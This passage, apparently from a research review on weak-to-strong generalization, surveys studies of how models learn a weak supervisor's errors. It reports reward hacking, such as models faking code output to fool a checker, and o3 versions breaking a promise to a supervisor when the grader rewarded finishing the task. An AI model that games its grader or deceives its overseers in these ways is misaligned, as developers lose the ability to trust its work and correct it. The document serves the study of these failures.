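Burns and colleagues predicted that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation. A sufficiently strong student can represent its supervisor, and nothing predicts the weak labels better than the supervisor, so with enough data the student should learn to imitate it. Li and Cai's formula gives the same result. As the student becomes able to represent every function, Qf and Qe shrink to zero and the student's error becomes ‖e‖², the same as the supervisor's.

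The argument holds when the labels are predictable from the examples, but it fails for independent flips, because even a perfect model of the labeller could not predict the next flip. The student can at best estimate the probability η + (1 − 2η)p, and the more likely answer is then the right one. It may memorise wrong labels on its training examples, but this does not help it predict labels on new ones. With unlimited fresh data, PGR approaches 1 for independent flips and 0 for predictable errors.

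This assumes that the student gives its most likely answer. Language models often sample an answer from their probabilities instead. A student that has learned that 30% of labels are flipped would then answer wrongly 30% of the time, even on clear-cut questions, and its PGR would be 0.

An error can also be random in origin and still be systematic for the student. A supervisor trained on a small, noisy dataset makes mistakes that depend on which examples happened to be in it. After training, it repeats those mistakes on similar examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses this case for a supervisor and a student that are equally capable linear models, with the student trained until it fits its labels as well as it can. The student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range.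 With too few, it cannot learn the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise.

Zeinalpour and Najafi found two regimes for students with more features than their supervisors. In one, the student again outperforms its supervisor only within a limited range of label counts. In the other, it does so only once it has enough features. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features.

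A student can improve on its supervisor by a large margin before it starts to imitate the supervisor's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks in which only the final layer is trained. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. For other training lengths and target functions, the improvement is smaller or absent.

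Networks that learn their own features can show the same rise and fall. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) had a linear image classifier supervise a nonlinear one on artificial images. Some images contained an easy clue to the right label, some a hard clue and some both. The supervisor could do no better than guess on images with only a hard clue. With plenty of data, the student reached near-zero test error while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. When training continued until the student fitted all of them, its test error rose almost to the supervisor's level.

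Imitation therefore need not increase at every stage as students become more capable, and the largest students tested in 2023 copied the fewest mistakes. The unlimited-data argument applies to a student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes and has enough labels to learn them. A model can be far better at a task without meeting either condition.

### Where the theory stops

Charikar and colleagues' guarantee, Li and Cai's formula and Wu and colleagues' analysis all use squared error, whereas developers usually train language models with cross-entropy. Xu, Yao and colleagues' result extends to cross-entropy, but its remainder depends on an average over possible supervisors that generally can't be computed. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. Their theory also requires every supervisor to train the same linear student with the same settings, which excludes ordinary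 full training, where the model's features change as it learns. Wu and colleagues defend linear models by arguing that fine-tuning a large language model behaves approximately like linear regression on fixed features.

The student models in Oh and colleagues' study learn features, but from artificial images made of three patches. Lang and colleagues' bound covers classification and does not require a linear student, but applying it requires a value of c, which they measured for film reviews labelled by a two-word rule. Nobody has worked out P for a large language model, so we cannot use any of these results to predict how many of a person's mistakes such a model would learn.

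## From model errors to human errors: supervising superhuman models

People make random errors, but they also make systematic ones that follow from their beliefs, habits and blind spots. A superhuman model could average out the random errors. Whether it would also correct the systematic ones depends largely on how well it can predict them.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, because a superhuman model will probably imitate people more easily than their student models imitated small supervisor models. They called this difference "imitation saliency". A student that already represents its supervisor's mistakes may need few labels to start copying them, so imitation could begin earlier under human supervisors than it did in the 2023 experiments.

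They described a second difference, "pretraining leakage". Their student models were pretrained on text by people who could already do the tasks, which may have made the right answers easy to draw out. A superhuman model may have to learn some of its abilities without such examples. Burns and colleagues did not measure either effect. They suggested that later researchers try other weak supervisors, such as third graders.

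However, a student can't imitate every human mistake. Suppose many people label the same kind of question, and the student cannot tell who gave which label. If 30% of them believe a myth, most of the labels are still correct and the student can learn the right answer, but if 70% believe it, a student that predicts the labels well will repeat the myth.

### How much of the students' error was copying?

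In 2024, commenters on an online forum argued over whether the OpenAI results supported Yudkowsky's claim that models learn their raters' predictable errors. One of them made a rough estimate from the published charts for language tasks. The supervisor was right on about 60 questions in 100. The student agreed with about 90% of those correct answers, so it got 6 wrong. It also agreed with about 70% of the supervisor's 40 wrong answers, which added 28 errors, for a total of 34. The commenter attributed those 28 errors to copying and concluded that copying was the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

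Another commenter objected that two models can make the same mistake without either copying the other, because some questions are hard for both and the models share traits. Students about as large as their supervisor gave answers very similar to the supervisor's, but they would have made roughly the same mistakes if they had been trained on ground truth.

The weak labels reduced the student's accuracy by the difference between the strong ceiling and the accuracy it reached. The charts used for the estimate did not show the ceiling. If the ceiling was 90%, the student would have been wrong on 10% of examples even with perfect labels, and the weak labels lowered its accuracy by 24 percentage points. If the ceiling was 75%, they lowered it by only 9 points.

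A more optimistic participant also pointed out that larger students copied fewer mistakes. But the commenter who had raised the problem of shared mistakes considered the appendix the strongest reason to doubt that the main results were relevant, because the students there copied heavily when the errors were easy to predict. Even if the estimate of 28 points were right, it would apply only to supervisors whose errors were hard for large students to fit.

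### Supervisors and students that err alike

No direct replication of the six-labeller experiment appears to have been published, although a limited search could have missed one. Later studies test parts of the explanation.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Before training each student, the researchers measured how much more often it agreed with its supervisor than their accuracies would predict. Across models and tasks, the correlation between this similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, so this difference explains much of the raw correlation.

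On average, the untrained students were 75.1% accurate, their supervisors 79.2%, the students trained on weak labels 82.5%, and the students trained on ground truth 86.3%. These averages correspond to a PGR of about 0.46. Where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on ground truth was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. The student trained on weak labels was also right in 42.2% of the cases where the supervisor was right and the student trained on ground truth was wrong. Students therefore learn some useful knowledge from a weak supervisor, which they would lose if they simply learned to disagree with it.

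The similarity score counts mistakes that the two models share before training. A superhuman model could have quite different weaknesses from a person and still predict that person's mistakes, much as a chess teacher can predict a beginner's blunders without making them. In that case, low similarity would not protect the student model from learning to imitate the mistakes.

The score matters more directly when developers use one AI model to supervise another. The researchers compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

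### Supervisors that rely on misleading cues

Photographs often show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when a supervisor with this weakness labels data for a stronger student. They call unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, the minority group.

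Their theory compares the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data with its share of the data that the supervisor labels. If the shares are equal, the student outperforms its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the student can fail to outperform it even with unlimited weak labels, and the student's advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. A change from 10% to 20% gives a squared difference of 0.01, while a change from 10% to 50% gives 0.16.

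The theory covers linear regression, but Liu and colleagues found the same trends in classification experiments. Someone who learned to review ordinary code may face a similar shift when reviewing a superhuman model's code, because unusual cases would be more common than in the reviewer's training.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a remedy that does not require identifying the minority group. After training the student on the weak labels, they train it again on the examples where it is most confident. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models. But like the confidence loss, it could reinforce mistakes the student has already learned.

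### When a model can seek out its supervisor's mistakes

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples before the student's training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the supervisor judges. If the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the supervisor approves, it can produce more answers of that kind, so the supervisor's error rate can rise during training.

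In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums with decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using a program that checked the answers, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the models eventually reached about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect checker.

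Some predictable errors also did little lasting damage. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and went on improving at arithmetic. It could avoid the error and still earn its reward by answering correctly.

Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. In one test the checker approved any answer containing "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still reasoned mostly correctly, but they stopped improving because every answer earned the reward. With the "python" error, models wrote what looked like code and made up its output, which earned full reward but ruined their arithmetic.

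Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the triggering pattern appears before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Common patterns lead to collapse if they go with worse answers and usually to a plateau if they go with better ones. Rare patterns that go with worse answers tend to disappear before the model can exploit them.

These tests did not hold error rates equal, but one comparison separates the effect of the error pattern from that of the error rate. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training with it produced worse final results, especially for OLMo. It probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

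Other studies show that models can tolerate random errors, but only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

In another case, the supervisor was a language model that tended to approve generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". But software tests that accepted some wrong programs did not reduce accuracy on new problems, because the model being trained never learned to produce more of those programs. A systematic error in a reward is most dangerous when a model can learn to produce the outputs that are wrongly rewarded.

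This evidence comes mostly from automated checkers and mathematics. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The evidence does not show how often a superhuman model would find exploitable errors in human judgement.

### Do models learn to follow the grader?

A model that knows what its grader rewards may still do what its developers want instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models follow their grader or their developers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

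The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

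| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders as training went on. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

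These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that would make a weak supervisor's mistakes more harmful, although they cover only one training run and did not involve such mistakes. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader may give the answer that the grader wrongly prefers, even if it could give a better one. This resembles the human simulator, except that the model here follows its beliefs about what an automated grader rewards rather than what a person would conclude.

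### Training without the unreliable labels

One way to avoid teaching a model its supervisor's mistakes is to train it only on questions people can answer reliably and hope it applies the same skill to harder ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests that this approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, may be especially useful when labels on hard tasks contain systematic errors.

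Correct labels remove the direct incentive to copy mistakes, but they do not rule out a human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out. The supervisor must also know which questions are easy. A grader who misgrades every long answer may feel as sure about those as about short ones. If so, a developer who selects examples by the grader's confidence will keep the bad labels in the training set.

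Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. It looks for a pattern in the model's answers or internal activity that behaves as truth should, for instance by assigning opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. This avoids errors from human labels, but the method may find some other pattern that is more prominent in the model than truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on this problem. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than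 2.

Another test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a superhuman model, what people believe might be a more prominent pattern than what is true, in which case these methods would again produce a human simulator, even without human labels.

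Easy-to-hard training did better on a different problem, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the available training examples were safe. A probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers reached an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, the same approach scored only 0.67. Combining the two approaches helped in some cases but did not solve the problem reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or full training of the model, so other versions of these approaches may do better.

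### What the automated researchers solved

Anthropic reports that Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat task, with Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen 3-4B-Base as the strong student. The supervisor was an ordinary small model, so its mistakes may have been hard to imitate, as weak supervisors' mistakes were in 2023. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break down the supervisor's errors or compare them with errors designed to be easy to imitate. We can't infer from this result how well the same method would work if the supervisors were humans who shared a misconception.

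The agents could also submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR, which a real supervisor could not calculate because it requires ground truth. Over 800 cumulative hours of research, they could keep whatever worked on this task and these models. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

Handing more safety research to AI agents could also create new systematic errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Ten papers that seem to show a new model is safe would provide much less evidence if they all relied on the same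 false assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often it does. They worry that a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Measuring the pattern of errors

Developers who rely on weak supervision should measure where their supervisors go wrong as well as how often. They can have experts check a sample of the labels, then train a model to predict which labels the experts will reject. If the model can do this on examples it has not seen, at least some of the errors are systematic and a capable student could learn them. Failure would not prove that the errors are random, because a stronger model might still find a pattern.

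Developers most need to find the groups in which the supervisor is wrong more often than right, as the grader in the earlier example is on long answers. More labels from that grader, or from others with the same habit, will not correct the student. Once developers know the pattern, they can discard the grader's labels on long answers and ask experts to label some of those answers instead.

Occasional access to ground truth can help. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step, models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse caused by the "python" error required a perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct reasoning.

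In 2025, Anthropic proposed testbeds for studying this problem before it arises with superhuman models. Researchers would start with a student model, a correct reward signal, R*, and a flawed signal, R, that differs from R* in ways the student can predict and learn to exploit. They would then try to use the student's own abilities to build a signal, R′, that is closer to R*. Because the researchers know R*, they can check whether a remedy has removed the errors or merely hidden them. They could also add a second flawed signal with the same number of errors, but random ones, to show how much of the damage occurs because R's errors are systematic.

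Experiments with artificial errors would still not show how predictable people's errors are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot. The non-experts' answers would contain real human mistakes, and the experts' answers would serve as ground truth.
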